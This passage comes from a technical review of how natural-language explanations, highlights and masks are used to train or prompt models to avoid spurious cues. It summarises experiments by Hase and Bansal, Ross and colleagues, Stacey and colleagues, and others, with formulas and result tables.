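| Patches with gate and interpreter | 93.2 | 100.0 | 72.9 |

Further training on just 16 labelled slang reviews matched the patches' accuracy on slang, but accuracy on the literal sentences fell as the number of training examples grew, presumably because the model was learning that "bomb" means "good". Testing only on slang would not have revealed this shortcut. On the couples task, matching seven patches took more than 100 labelled examples. These counts don't include the work of finding the faults, since Murty and colleagues wrote the patches after reading 10 to 20 of the model's errors.

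In the couples task, a patch also sometimes corrected an answer when the patch's condition did not hold. Murty and colleagues checked by hand the cases where patching changed a wrong answer to a right one. The chosen patch's condition held in 72.3 per cent of them, but for the patch about widows the figure was only 19.6 per cent. Six of the seven patches gave a lower F1 than the original model when used alone, because the gate often applied them to the wrong sentences. When all seven were available, the gate usually ranked a better patch first.

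A patch can also contain a spurious cue. One of the seven patches labels two people as married if they have a son together. That is often correct, but unmarried couples also have sons, and a model that follows the patch will wrongly label them as married.

### Retrieving explanations of other examples

Comparing every input with every explanation becomes impractical when a dataset has thousands of them. Hase and Bansal had the model retrieve a few from the training data:

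$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\theta(y \mid x, e)\; p_\eta(e \mid x)$$

This is a practical version of the integral in the paper's general formula, with an explanation e in the role of Z. A retriever with parameters η encodes the input and each explanation as vectors, scores how well they match, and keeps the k best explanations. A classifier with parameters θ predicts the label from the input and each retrieved explanation, and the sum weights these predictions by the retriever's probabilities. Training can adjust both parts, so that the retriever favours explanations that lead the classifier to the correct label. The system never retrieves an example's own explanation.

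Hase and Bansal tested this on an artificial counting task. One input is a sequence of 20 numbers that starts with 962 and 1. The other 18 include two 80s, one 40, two 27s and seven 17s, and the rest are filler. The explanation for this sequence is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). The number 962 links the sequence to its explanation. The second number in the sequence, 1, means the label depends on the first pair in the explanation, 80 and 40. There are more 80s than 40s, so the label is 1. If the second number had been 2, the label would have depended on whether there were more 17s than 27s.

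The 5,000 training sequences formed 500 groups of ten, and each group had its own first number and explanation. For a new sequence beginning with 962, the model can therefore use the explanation from an earlier sequence with the same first number. Suppose the retriever gives that explanation a weight of 0.9 and an irrelevant one 0.1. If the classifier gives label 1 a probability of 0.99 with the relevant explanation and 0.5 with the irrelevant one, the overall probability of label 1 is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.94.

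Accuracy was under 65 per cent without explanations, over 95 per cent with retrieval, and about 98 per cent with a trained retriever. Training on ten times as many sequences without explanations raised accuracy to only 87 per cent.

By varying the task, Hase and Bansal arrived at six preconditions for this kind of success:

- The explanation must help the model infer something that it cannot infer as well from the input. When there were only a few groups, the model worked out which numbers to count without help.
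- An easily computed feature must link inputs to explanations. Without the first number in the sequence, accuracy fell from 98.6 to 54.7 per cent.
- Explanations must be relevant to other examples. When every sequence had a different explanation, retrieval helped more if similar first numbers went with similar pairs to count.
- The classifier must be able to interpret the explanations, or learn to.
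- The classifier must be reasonably good before the retriever starts training. Training both from the start failed.
- The retriever must also start out reasonably good. A version of RoBERTa (a model similar to BERT) without earlier training in comparing sentences never learned to retrieve.

### Choosing between two features that agree

In the 962 sequence, both pairs give the same label, since there are also more 17s than 27s, so a model that counts the wrong pair still gets the right answer. Hase and Bansal used this to test whether explanations lead a model to the feature that determines the label (the causal feature) or to one that is only correlated with it.

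The experiment varied how often the two pairs agreed in the training data, while in the test data they agreed half the time. The model received the correct explanation directly, so poor retrieval could not affect the result. When the pairs agreed half the time in training too, the full explanation gave over 99 per cent accuracy. When they always agreed in training, accuracy was only about 75 per cent. A model can score 75 per cent by answering 1 whenever either comparison supports that answer, because this is always right when the pairs agree and right half the time when they do not.

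Cutting the explanation down to the two numbers that mattered, such as 80 and 40, gave worse results. Accuracy was about 75 per cent even when the pairs agreed only half the time in training. A person would find the shorter version clearer, but Hase and Bansal point out that the model receives two more numbers at the end of a list of numbers. Nothing indicated that they were an instruction.

So the explanations led the model to use the causal feature only when it could learn to interpret their form and some training examples separated the two features. If "sleeping" appeared only in contradictions, an explanation about incompatible activities might likewise fail to stop a model from relying on the word. The comparison is limited because a language model has already learned a lot about English sentences but nothing about these lists. Hase and Bansal expect pretraining on text to teach larger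 models how to interpret explanations.

### No gains on real datasets

Hase and Bansal then tried retrieval on e-SNLI, TACRED and SemEval, a dataset of relations between nouns. With all the training data, retrieval changed accuracy from 91.06 to 91.41 per cent on e-SNLI, from 88.29 to 88.59 on TACRED and from 76.94 to 76.91 on SemEval. None of these differences was statistically significant, nor were any with smaller training sets. Doubling the TACRED training data from 5,000 to 10,000 examples raised the accuracy of the model without explanations by 1.28 points.

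Hase and Bansal suggest that at least one precondition fails on these datasets but could not determine which. For e-SNLI, it seems likely to be the first. Two of its explanations, for different pairs, are "Not all babies are blonde" and "Not all girls have blonde hair". Retrieving one could help with the other, but a pretrained model probably knows both facts already. TACRED had only 169 explanations, and the examples Hase and Bansal give describe a phrase between two names, which a model can learn from labelled sentences. They also trained the whole language model, and Cui and Chen found that ExpBERT's explanations help less in that setting.

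### Explanations in a prompt

A large language model can use explanations without further training. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains several solved examples followed by a new question. Each solved example can include an explanation, but the new question has none, so no explanation can leak its answer. In 2022, Murty and colleagues informally tried giving GPT-3 their patches in a prompt and found that it did not use them correctly.

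*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) tested four later models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B. Each prompt had six solved examples, chosen from questions that the same model had answered wrongly without examples. The six datasets were ECQA, e-SNLI, a sarcasm task, true-or-false logical expressions, questions about what caused an event, and arithmetic word problems, with 168 to 310 items used from each.

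The explanations came from people, from the model under test, or from a separate call asking GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini to explain the correct answer. Only ECQA and e-SNLI had human explanations. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over the four models, with six randomly chosen examples in the prompt. "Step by step" is a prompt without examples that asks the model to reason before answering.

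| Dataset | Step by step | Examples only | Human | Self-written | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 75.6 | 79.1 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| e-SNLI | 59.1 | 72.4 | 72.6 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
| Sarcasm | 75.2 | 58.7 | – | 55.6 | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| Logical expressions | 80.6 | 67.1 | – | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Causes | 64.8 | 61.9 | – | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| Arithmetic | 80.9 | 72.4 | – | 69.0 | 76.8 | 76.5 |

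Dhaini and colleagues conclude that explanations often improve accuracy on non-arithmetic tasks, and that those written by people or another model are the most reliable. The large gains are on the sarcasm and logical expression tasks. Human explanations lowered accuracy on ECQA from 79.1 to 77.3 per cent and barely changed it on e-SNLI, from 72.4 to 72.6. The e-SNLI test has about 160 pairs, so a difference of 0.2 points is less than one pair.

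Other runs used the same six examples with and without explanations, which allows a closer comparison. With one method of choosing the examples, human explanations lowered accuracy on ECQA from 80.4 to 77.4 per cent and raised it on e-SNLI from 73.7 to 76.2. With another method, they lowered accuracy on both, from 79.6 to 78.3 on ECQA and from 74.9 to 74.1 on e-SNLI. Human explanations did not consistently help in these runs, although the models date from 2024 and newer ones may respond differently.

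Even the large gains may come from the model working through the problem rather than from what the explanations contain, because prompts with explanations also told the model to write one for the new question. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, with no examples, raised accuracy on logical expressions from 51.6 to 80.6 per cent. A fairer comparison would have the model write out its reasoning in every condition.

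### Swapping and selecting the explanations

Dhaini and colleagues tested whether an explanation has to match its example by keeping the six questions and answers and shuffling the explanations among questions from the same dataset. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.2 points for human explanations, 3.8 for those the model wrote itself, 10.2 for those by GPT-4o-mini and 6.4 for those by o3-mini. They also tried explanations from a different dataset, using only externally written ones, and accuracy fell by 7.5 points.

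The averages don't show how differently shuffling affected the two datasets with human explanations. On e-SNLI, shuffling lowered accuracy by 10.6 points, to about 8 points below the score for the same examples with no explanations. On ECQA, accuracy rose by 0.2 points, so an explanation of the wrong question worked as well as the right one. The e-SNLI result shows that mismatched explanations can lower accuracy, but not that correct ones raise it much.

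Dhaini and colleagues also tested whether more faithful explanations make better examples. They scored the self-written explanations with two automatic measures of faithfulness, which disagreed about half the time, and chose the six examples that scored highest on each. Compared with randomly chosen examples, these raised average accuracy by 1.0 point with one measure and 0.9 with the other. The lowest-scoring examples reduced it by 3.5 and 4.1 points.

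The arithmetic dataset has a large effect on these averages. With one measure, the gain depends on a 35-point rise for Llama 70B on it, and accuracy fell slightly over the other five datasets. With the other measure, choosing the *least* faithful explanations raised accuracy on those five datasets by 2.8 points, compared with 1.1 points for the most faithful.

It is also unclear what these explanations could be faithful to. The model had answered the questions wrongly, and Dhaini and colleagues gave it the correct answers before it wrote the explanations they used. The explanations therefore cannot describe how the model reached its original answers, whatever their scores.

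## Using explanations to constrain which features a model uses

A model that reads or writes explanations can still base its answer on any feature that predicts the label. Other methods try to influence this directly by adding a term to the training loss that depends on which features the model uses. In Hase and Bansal's scheme, the explanation acts as a prior because it favours some models over others that fit the labels equally well.

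### Highlights as supervision

Early work of this kind used highlighted passages as explanations. According to the survey *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (2023), Zaidan and colleagues proposed "annotator rationales" in 2007 and tested them on film reviews. Annotators marked the passages that supported a review's label, and the classifier learned from both the passages and the label.

In 2016, Zhang, Marshall and Wallace used highlights to supervise a neural network's attention. Attention is a set of weights, adding up to 1, that determines how much each part of a text contributes to the network's summary of it. Supervising it means penalising the network when its weights differ from the annotator's highlights. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) cites both systems as evidence that highlights can improve accuracy, and reports that human judges preferred explanations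 from supervised attention to those from ordinary attention. This preference is evidence that the explanations are more plausible, but not that they are more faithful.

### Penalising gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, marked the features that a model should ignore. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

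The first term is the usual label loss, where y<sub>nk</sub> is 1 if k is the correct label for example n, and ŷ<sub>nk</sub> is the probability the model gives it. In the second term, x<sub>nd</sub> is the value of feature d in example n, and A<sub>nd</sub> is 1 if an annotator marked that feature as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative, called the input gradient, measures how much the model's output would change if the feature changed slightly. The last term keeps the parameters small.

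The penalty applies to irrelevant features and does not reward the model for using relevant ones. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez explain that even a relevant feature should often have a small gradient when the model is sure of its answer, and that nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

The sleeping family shows how this works with two features. Let x<sub>1</sub> be 1 if the activities in the two sentences exclude each other and −1 if they do not. Let x<sub>2</sub> be 1 if the hypothesis contains "sleeping" and −1 if it does not. A logistic regression gives the probability of a contradiction as

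$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)}}$$

If both features are 1 for every contradiction in the training data and −1 for every other pair, the label loss depends only on the sum of their weights. The loss can therefore be equally low for a model that compares the activities and one that checks for the word "sleeping".

If an annotator marks x<sub>2</sub> as irrelevant, the penalty for each example is λ<sub>1</sub>(1 − 2p)²w<sub>2</sub>², because the derivative of log p + log(1 − p) with respect to x<sub>2</sub> is (1 − 2p)w<sub>2</sub>. The table compares three models, with λ<sub>1</sub> set to 0.01. The last column gives each model's probability of "contradiction" for a pair whose activities exclude each other but whose hypothesis does not contain "sleeping".

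| w<sub>1</sub> (activities) | w<sub>2</sub> ("sleeping") | Label loss | Penalty | Contradiction without "sleeping" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.018 | 0.084 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.037 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.98 |

Only the third model gets the new pair right, and the penalty is the only term that favours it. The term that keeps parameters small would favour the second model, since 2² + 2² is less than 4² + 0², but that model would do no better than chance on the new pair.

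Gradient descent shifts weight from the second feature to the first. When the weights start at w<sub>1</sub> = 1 and w<sub>2</sub> = 3, the label loss pushes both up with a gradient of 0.018. The penalty pushes w<sub>2</sub> down with a gradient of 0.062 and w<sub>1</sub> down with a gradient of only 0.006, so w<sub>1</sub> rises and w<sub>2</sub> falls.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez produced the same kind of switch in a neural network. They made tiny images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. The network always learned the corner rule by default, but it learned the top-row rule when they penalised it for using the corner pixels. This took about 1,000 annotated images, or 50 if every batch of training data included some of them.

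A harder test used handwritten digits with a grey patch added to a corner of each image. The patch's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network scored 96 per cent on the ordinary digits and 55 per cent with the patches. Penalising its gradients on the patches restored its accuracy to the level for ordinary digits.

The strength of the penalty, λ<sub>1</sub>, is hard to set. Researchers normally choose such values by accuracy on validation data, but this data often contains the same cue, so a model that uses the cue scores higher. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez instead recommend increasing λ<sub>1</sub> until the penalty and the label loss are about the same size.

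### From a sentence to attention weights

A free-text explanation does not mark which input features matter, so researchers have to derive them from its wording. Camburu and colleagues suggested using the highlights in e-SNLI to supervise attention. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) supervised attention with both the highlights and the free-text explanations, matching words in the explanations to words in the input.

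In one of their examples, the premise is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera", the hypothesis is "A dog is sleeping in his bed", and the explanation is "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims." Leaving out stop words (very common words such as "a" and "is"), the explanation shares "dog" and "swims" with the premise and "dog" and "sleeping" with the hypothesis. If e<sub>i</sub> is 1 for these four words and 0 for the rest, the target attention for word i is

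$$d_i = \frac{e_i}{\sum_k e_k}$$

so each of the four gets a target of 0.25. BERT's final layer has 12 sets of attention weights, called heads. Stacey and colleagues supervised some of those that feed the marker at the start of the input, from which BERT predicts the label. With a<sub>hi</sub> as the attention that head h gives to word i, and H as the number of supervised heads, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLI}} + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i}(a_{hi}-d_i)^2$$

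A head that gives 0.7 of its attention to "sleeping" and 0.1 to each of the other three words adds 0.45² + 3 × 0.15² = 0.27 to the inner sum. Training reduces this by moving attention from "sleeping" to the other three, including the words in the premise.

Supervising three heads worked best. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over 25 runs. All models were trained on SNLI and received no explanations at test time. SNLI-hard contains the SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, and HANS contains pairs on which common shortcuts based on sentence structure fail.

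| Test set | BERT | BERT with supervised attention |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 |
| MultiNLI | 72.40 | 73.28 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 |

The gains are small but consistent on the first three test sets. The gain on HANS was no longer significant after correcting for testing on several datasets. HANS has only two labels, so 58 per cent is not far above guessing. By comparison, a four-model pipeline that writes explanations before answering gained 1.02 points on SNLI and lost 0.85 on MultiNLI.

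The content of the explanations seems to matter here. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the attention targets within each sentence, accuracy fell to 89.50 per cent on SNLI and 78.84 per cent on SNLI-hard, both below BERT without attention supervision. In contrast, when Cui and Chen trained BERT along with the classifier, random words worked about as well as real explanations.

Supervision also increased attention to the premise. The premise and the marker after it received 23 per cent of the final layer's attention in ordinary BERT and 51 per cent when all 12 heads were supervised. This fits the larger gain on SNLI-hard, where the hypothesis alone is misleading.

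But word matching discards most of an explanation's meaning. "Cannot" and "while" express why the dog pair is a contradiction, but neither word appears in the input. In the dinner pair, "couple" and "son" get a target of zero because the annotator wrote "family". The words that do match are close to a highlight and help about as much. On SNLI's development set, free-text explanations raised accuracy by 0.46 points, highlights by 0.52, and the two together by 0.57.

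### Describing cues and concepts in words

More recent work on images uses models that connect pictures with text, so a text description can constrain an image classifier. Language models generate the descriptions, which saves annotation work, but no person has explained any particular label.

CLIP scores how well a caption fits an image, and can classify a photo by choosing among captions such as "a photo of a husky". Fine-tuning it on a particular dataset can make it rely more on backgrounds. To limit this, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *StarFT*, asked a language model to list possible spurious correlations in image classification, and it suggested background, texture and resolution. They then asked for specific phrases describing these, such as "in the mountains", and attached the phrases to the captions.

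During fine-tuning, StarFT compares how the original and fine-tuned models match each image with captions like "a photo of a husky in the mountains". It leaves out captions that name the image's true class. If q̃<sub>i</sub> and q<sub>i</sub> are the two models' probabilities over the remaining captions for image i, the extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Star}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde{q}_i \,\|\, q_i)$$

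where N is the number of images in the batch and D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The model can still learn the labels, but it pays a price for changing how it responds to the described backgrounds.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and tested it on Waterbirds, which puts some water birds on land backgrounds and some land birds on water. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the original CLIP got 25.9 per cent right. Fine-tuning without StarFT's extra loss lowered this to 21.5 per cent. StarFT raised it to 40.2 per cent, though the model still misclassified most of the group.

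The descriptions themselves may contribute little to the improvement. Average accuracy on four altered versions of ImageNet was 60.6 per cent without the extra loss, 63.2 with plain captions, 63.8 with random words attached and 64.2 with descriptions of spurious cues. Staying close to the original model therefore accounts for most of the gain, and describing the cue rather than adding random words accounts for 0.4 points. This breakdown does not cover Waterbirds, where descriptions of backgrounds might matter more.

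Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, describe the genuine features instead. A language model lists concepts for each class, such as "wings" and "long beak" for a bird, and a second model finds these in the image. The result is a mask S covering the parts of the image that show a listed concept. An attribution method then passes the classifier's output score back through its layers to give each position p in the image a relevance Φ<sub>p</sub> between 0 and 1. Fine-tuning minimises two terms:

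$$\ell_{\text{in}} = \underset{p\in S}{\text{mean}}\;\big[-\ln \Phi_p\big] \qquad \ell_{\text{out}} = \underset{p\in \bar{S}}{\text{mean}}\;\big[-\ln(1-\Phi_p)\big]$$

The first term rewards relevance inside the mask. The second penalises relevance outside it, in S̄, where the penalty is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, for a position with relevance 0.8 and 0.11 for one with relevance 0.1. A third term keeps the classifier's predictions stable.

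Elisha and colleagues fine-tuned on just 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. For those classes, average accuracy across four classifiers rose by 7.3 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photos that ordinary models get wrong, and by 6.1 on ObjectNet, which varies backgrounds and viewpoints. The gains were slightly larger for classes left out of fine-tuning, so the classifiers had not simply memorised where to look for particular objects.

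Here too, a cruder signal does almost as well. With a mask of the whole object, one classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 16.1 to 24.1 per cent, against 26.1 with the concept mask. Another comparison in the same paper gives 24.1 for the concept mask as well, so the difference may be noise. There, removing the reward for concepts left accuracy unchanged, while removing the penalty on everything else lowered it to 19.1. Most of the gain on these photos therefore came from the penalty, although the reward did help on artistic images.

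### Training on reasons and labels in turn

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that adding a penalty to the label loss often fails because the two can pull the parameters in opposite directions. In the two-feature case, they pulled w<sub>2</sub> in opposite directions, and the penalty had the stronger pull. In a network whose parameters serve many purposes, the two gradients may nearly cancel, and training may stall.

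Tao and Shokri's method therefore alternates between the two objectives. An annotator marks a small region of each image that is enough to justify its label. In the first stage, the network trains on the labels as usual. In the second, it processes the full image and a copy with everything outside the marked region blanked out. Training then adjusts only a single layer, placed between the feature extractor and the classifier, so that the features of the full image resemble those of the blanked copy. The explanations are masks, and Tao and Shokri have not tried free text.

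They tested this on photos of two blue bird species that differ mainly in beak size, and on simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round heads. They then repeated the training with a spurious cue, a small square whose colour or position revealed the class, and left the squares out of the test images. The table gives average percentage accuracy, and "gradient penalty" is their version of the 2017 method.

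| Training data | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Alternating stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 bird photos | 68.4 | 74.9 | 86.0 |
| 60 bird photos with squares | 69.8 | 73.3 | 87.8 |
| 1,000 drawings | 83.7 | 81.5 | 90.3 |
| 1,000 drawings with squares | 60.1 | 60.5 | 72.8 |

The alternating method was the most accurate in every case. Tao and Shokri take the results with squares as evidence that it learns more of the right reasons. But the bird photos are poor evidence of resistance to the cue, because the squares did not lower accuracy even for the network trained only on labels. The drawings are a better test because the squares did lower accuracy there, by 24 points for the label-only network and 17 points for the alternating method. The explanations therefore reduced the loss but did not prevent it. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method cannot force a model to use only the right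 reasons.

The gradient penalty did no better than labels alone on the drawings, although it had completely overcome the grey patches in the original experiment. The annotations in that experiment marked the patches, while Tao and Shokri's mark the evidence. Tao and Shokri also used much smaller training sets.

Someone who knows which cue a model should ignore could remove it from the data instead of penalising the model for using it. Dong and colleagues did this by deleting keywords from documents. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez prefer a penalty because annotations may be imprecise, and a model has no way to use a feature that was deleted by mistake.

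### Satisfying the constraint while using the cue

The gradient penalty acts on a measurement of the model's behaviour, and a model can reduce that measurement while still using the cue in the marked region. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) therefore overstates the penalty's effect when it describes it as preventing the model from focusing on that region.

A model can get around the constraint by using a related feature. If hypotheses with "sleeping" often contain "bed" too, and the annotator marked only "sleeping", the model can move its weight to "bed" without penalty.

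Another limitation is that input gradients, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez call "first-order" explanations, describe only the effect of a small change to the input. But a word is either present or absent. A neural network's output could be flat around both values of x<sub>2</sub>, the feature for "sleeping", and jump somewhere in between. The gradient with respect to x<sub>2</sub> would then be zero on every training example, yet deleting the word would still change the answer. The logistic regression can't represent such a jump, but a larger network can. Elisha and colleagues note that input gradients are often unstable or unfaithful for the type of image model they use, so they chose a different attribution method.

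Supervised attention has similar gaps. In Stacey and colleagues' best model, nine of the final layer's 12 heads were unsupervised. Earlier layers have also already mixed information between words, so attention to "swims" in the final layer can carry information about "sleeping". In the dog example, "sleeping" is a spurious cue but also part of the genuine reason, so it is one of the target words. A model could therefore divide its attention exactly as instructed and still answer from that word alone.

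An improved attribution map is therefore weak evidence of success when training has optimised the map. After concept-guided fine-tuning, relevance maps overlapped more with the objects in the images, but the loss had rewarded almost exactly that. Accuracy on inputs where the cue no longer helps is better evidence. Tao and Shokri trained networks on foxes and cats, then tested them on pictures of the heads alone, to which the same rule applies. With 100 training drawings, accuracy was 62.3 per cent for networks trained on labels alone and 81.3 per cent with their method.

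### Cues that nobody knows about

A person can rule out a cue such as the word "sleeping" or a grey patch only after noticing it. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) found that explanations of the trained model often fail to reveal such cues.

They planted cues in three sets of images (hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of dogs). One cue was a hospital tag, which appeared on the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. To test whether a model relied on a cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They called a model spurious if its predictions switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and normal if they switched less than 10 per cent of the time.

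For images with the tag, attribution maps from the spurious models highlighted it. But someone who doesn't know about the tag may inspect only images without it, where the maps didn't clearly reveal the problem. The maps also produced false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely each map resembled one that marked only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. For plain gradients on the dog photos, the average score was 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that ignored it. Reliance on a blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

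They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants saw explanations, and some knew about the possible cues. Among those who did not know about the cues, the median rating for a spurious model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types of explanation, so explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. Participants who knew about the cues rejected it, with a median rating of 2, only when they saw explanations that test the model's use of a named concept. These experiments all used images, and Adebayo and colleagues say that results for text depend on the task and the cue.

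Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a way to search for alternative models without anyone naming a cue to avoid. They train a model, mark the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and train another model that has to use different features. On the digits with grey patches, the second model was already as accurate as one trained on ordinary digits, but some later models relied on the patches again. A person still has to decide which model uses the most appropriate features.

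StarFT's language model can also generate cues, but only general ones such as "background". It would probably miss that one hospital's tag predicts a child's age. Following its suggestions can exclude useful features. A water background misleads a classifier on Waterbirds, but Elisha and colleagues give water as reasonable evidence that a bird is a duck. Adebayo and colleagues point out that deciding whether a cue is spurious takes knowledge of the subject.

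### Highlights that leave out necessary features

Tao and Shokri consider marking the right features much easier than listing all the wrong ones, but it works only if the marked features are sufficient on their own. In a film review that says "not terrible at all", an annotator might highlight only "terrible", assuming that any reader will see the "not". A model trained to ignore everything else would learn the wrong meaning of "terrible" from that review.

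Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, found that human highlights vary in whether they contain enough information to predict the label, and that the model that best reproduces the highlights is not necessarily the most accurate. They designed losses that account for both findings, and report more accurate predictions on three datasets, including a 3 per cent improvement on MultiRC, a reading comprehension task.

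## Whether writing explanations keeps a model off shortcuts

A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "sleeping" can have the same training loss as one that compares the two scenes, even when both must write the annotator's explanation. Writing explanations might still steer a model away from the cue in practice. To write that the family cannot be playing in the tide while sleeping, the model has to find the tide in the premise, and it may then use the tide for the label too. Ross and colleagues tested this and found that explanations can help when training data is scarce but tend to increase reliance on cues when there is more data. *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan, Meng and colleagues, 2023) reported large gains.

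### Measuring reliance on a shortcut

On an ordinary test set, a cue usually points to the right label, so researchers need examples on which it misleads.

Experts design challenge sets so that particular shortcuts give wrong answers. HANS targets shortcuts such as word overlap. A pair might have the premise "The lawyer thanked the judge" and the hypothesis "The judge thanked the lawyer". Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the premise does not entail it, so a model that treats overlap as entailment gets the pair wrong.

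Two models can get different HANS scores just because one trained for longer. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning BERT for more than ten passes through the data, instead of the usual three, significantly improves its score. A low score also doesn't necessarily come from a cue in the training data. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025), ordinary training reached only 54.3 per cent on HANS, close to guessing, even after the researchers deleted the training pairs that combined high word overlap with the label "entailment".

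Human-edited counterfactual pairs are another source. To make one, a person edits an existing input so that its label changes, for example by putting the sleeping family in bed.

Ross and colleagues also used the cues they had found in the training data to divide the ordinary test sets. In the hard subset the cues point to a wrong answer, and in the easy subset they point to the right one. They excluded examples with both kinds of cue, which left only 333 hard and 76 easy pairs from SNLI. The difference in accuracy between the two subsets suggests how much a model relies on the cues.

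These measures often disagree. For each model and amount of training data, Ross and colleagues calculated how much explanations changed each score and correlated the changes. The correlation between changes on HANS and on the edited pairs was only 0.27. Whether a training method appears to improve "robustness" can therefore depend on which test the researchers chose.

### Cues already in the data

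Ross and colleagues trained over 700 models with 140 to 774 million parameters, using two sizes each of T5, GPT-2 and BART, a pretrained text-to-text model like T5. They used 1,000 to 100,000 examples from e-SNLI and 1,000 to 7,598 from ECQA. The models wrote the label before the explanation.

On e-SNLI, explanations made BART and GPT-2 more robust when training data was limited. With more data, explanations lowered accuracy on the hard subset and widened the gap between easy and hard pairs for all of these models except BART-large. With explanations, T5 did worse on HANS at every amount of data, although the larger T5 had a smaller gap between easy and hard pairs from 5,000 examples upwards. Results on ECQA were mixed, and most improvements on its hard subset were about the size of their standard errors. Within each family, explanations generally helped the larger model more or hurt it less.

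The table shows results for BART-large trained on 1,000 e-SNLI examples, averaged over five runs. The last two columns give the change in percentage points from training on labels alone. For the shuffled version, Ross and colleagues reassigned the explanations so that none explained the pair it was attached to.

| Test | Labels only | Real explanations | Shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI test set | 84.62 | +1.05 | −0.59 |
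| Human-edited pairs | 71.20 | +1.75 | −2.11 |
| HANS | 50.18 | +0.44 | +0.86 |
| Pairs a hypothesis-only model gets wrong | 73.68 | +1.56 | −1.81 |
| Hard subset | 73.82 | +2.04 | −2.51 |
| Easy accuracy minus hard accuracy | 14.70 | −2.04 | +4.15 |

Ross and colleagues included the shuffled explanations to test whether any extra writing task, even an irrelevant one, might improve scores by keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely. The shuffled explanations lowered every score except the one on HANS, where all three versions were near chance, so the content of the explanations seems to matter.

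The effect is small, however. The gain on the hard subset was 2.04 points (standard error 0.91), or about seven pairs. For T5-large, real explanations lowered accuracy by 0.42 points on the hard subset and 1.13 points on HANS, while shuffled explanations raised accuracy on HANS by 3.02 points.

Ross and colleagues used ECQA to compare different kinds of explanation. With 1,000 examples, "positive" explanations, which say why the right answer is right, raised BART-large's accuracy on the hard subset by 2.2 points. "Negative" explanations, which go through the wrong options, lowered it by 3.7 points, and "freeflow" paragraphs, which combine the two, lowered it by 1.7. Negative and freeflow explanations are about twice as long as positive ones, but they still lowered accuracy when cut to the maximum length used for positive ones. Ross and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps more when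 it stays on the topic of the correct answer.

They say the other models follow a similar trend, but GPT-2 medium does not fit it well. Its accuracy on the hard subset rose by 0.9 points with positive explanations and by 2.1 points with freeflow ones.

### Cues planted by the researchers

Ludan and colleagues built training sets in which a cue perfectly predicted the label. They used four tasks with two labels each: judging whether a claim is true (CREAK), whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (e-SNLI), which of two sentences makes more sense (ComVE), and whether a social media post is offensive (SBIC). For each cue, they chose 500 training examples that had one label and the cue, and 500 that had the other label and no cue. The test examples came from the original data, where this link was absent.

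The main cues were above-median length, a first verb in the present tense, a plural first noun, and membership in one of two groups. A clustering algorithm had formed the groups from numerical representations of the texts, so a person reading the examples would be unlikely to notice this cue.

The table shows the accuracy of davinci, the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters). The results with a planted cue are averages over the four cues. With explanations, the model wrote its reason before its answer.

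| Dataset | No cue, labels only | No cue, explanations | Planted cue, labels only | Planted cue, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| CREAK | 84.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 |
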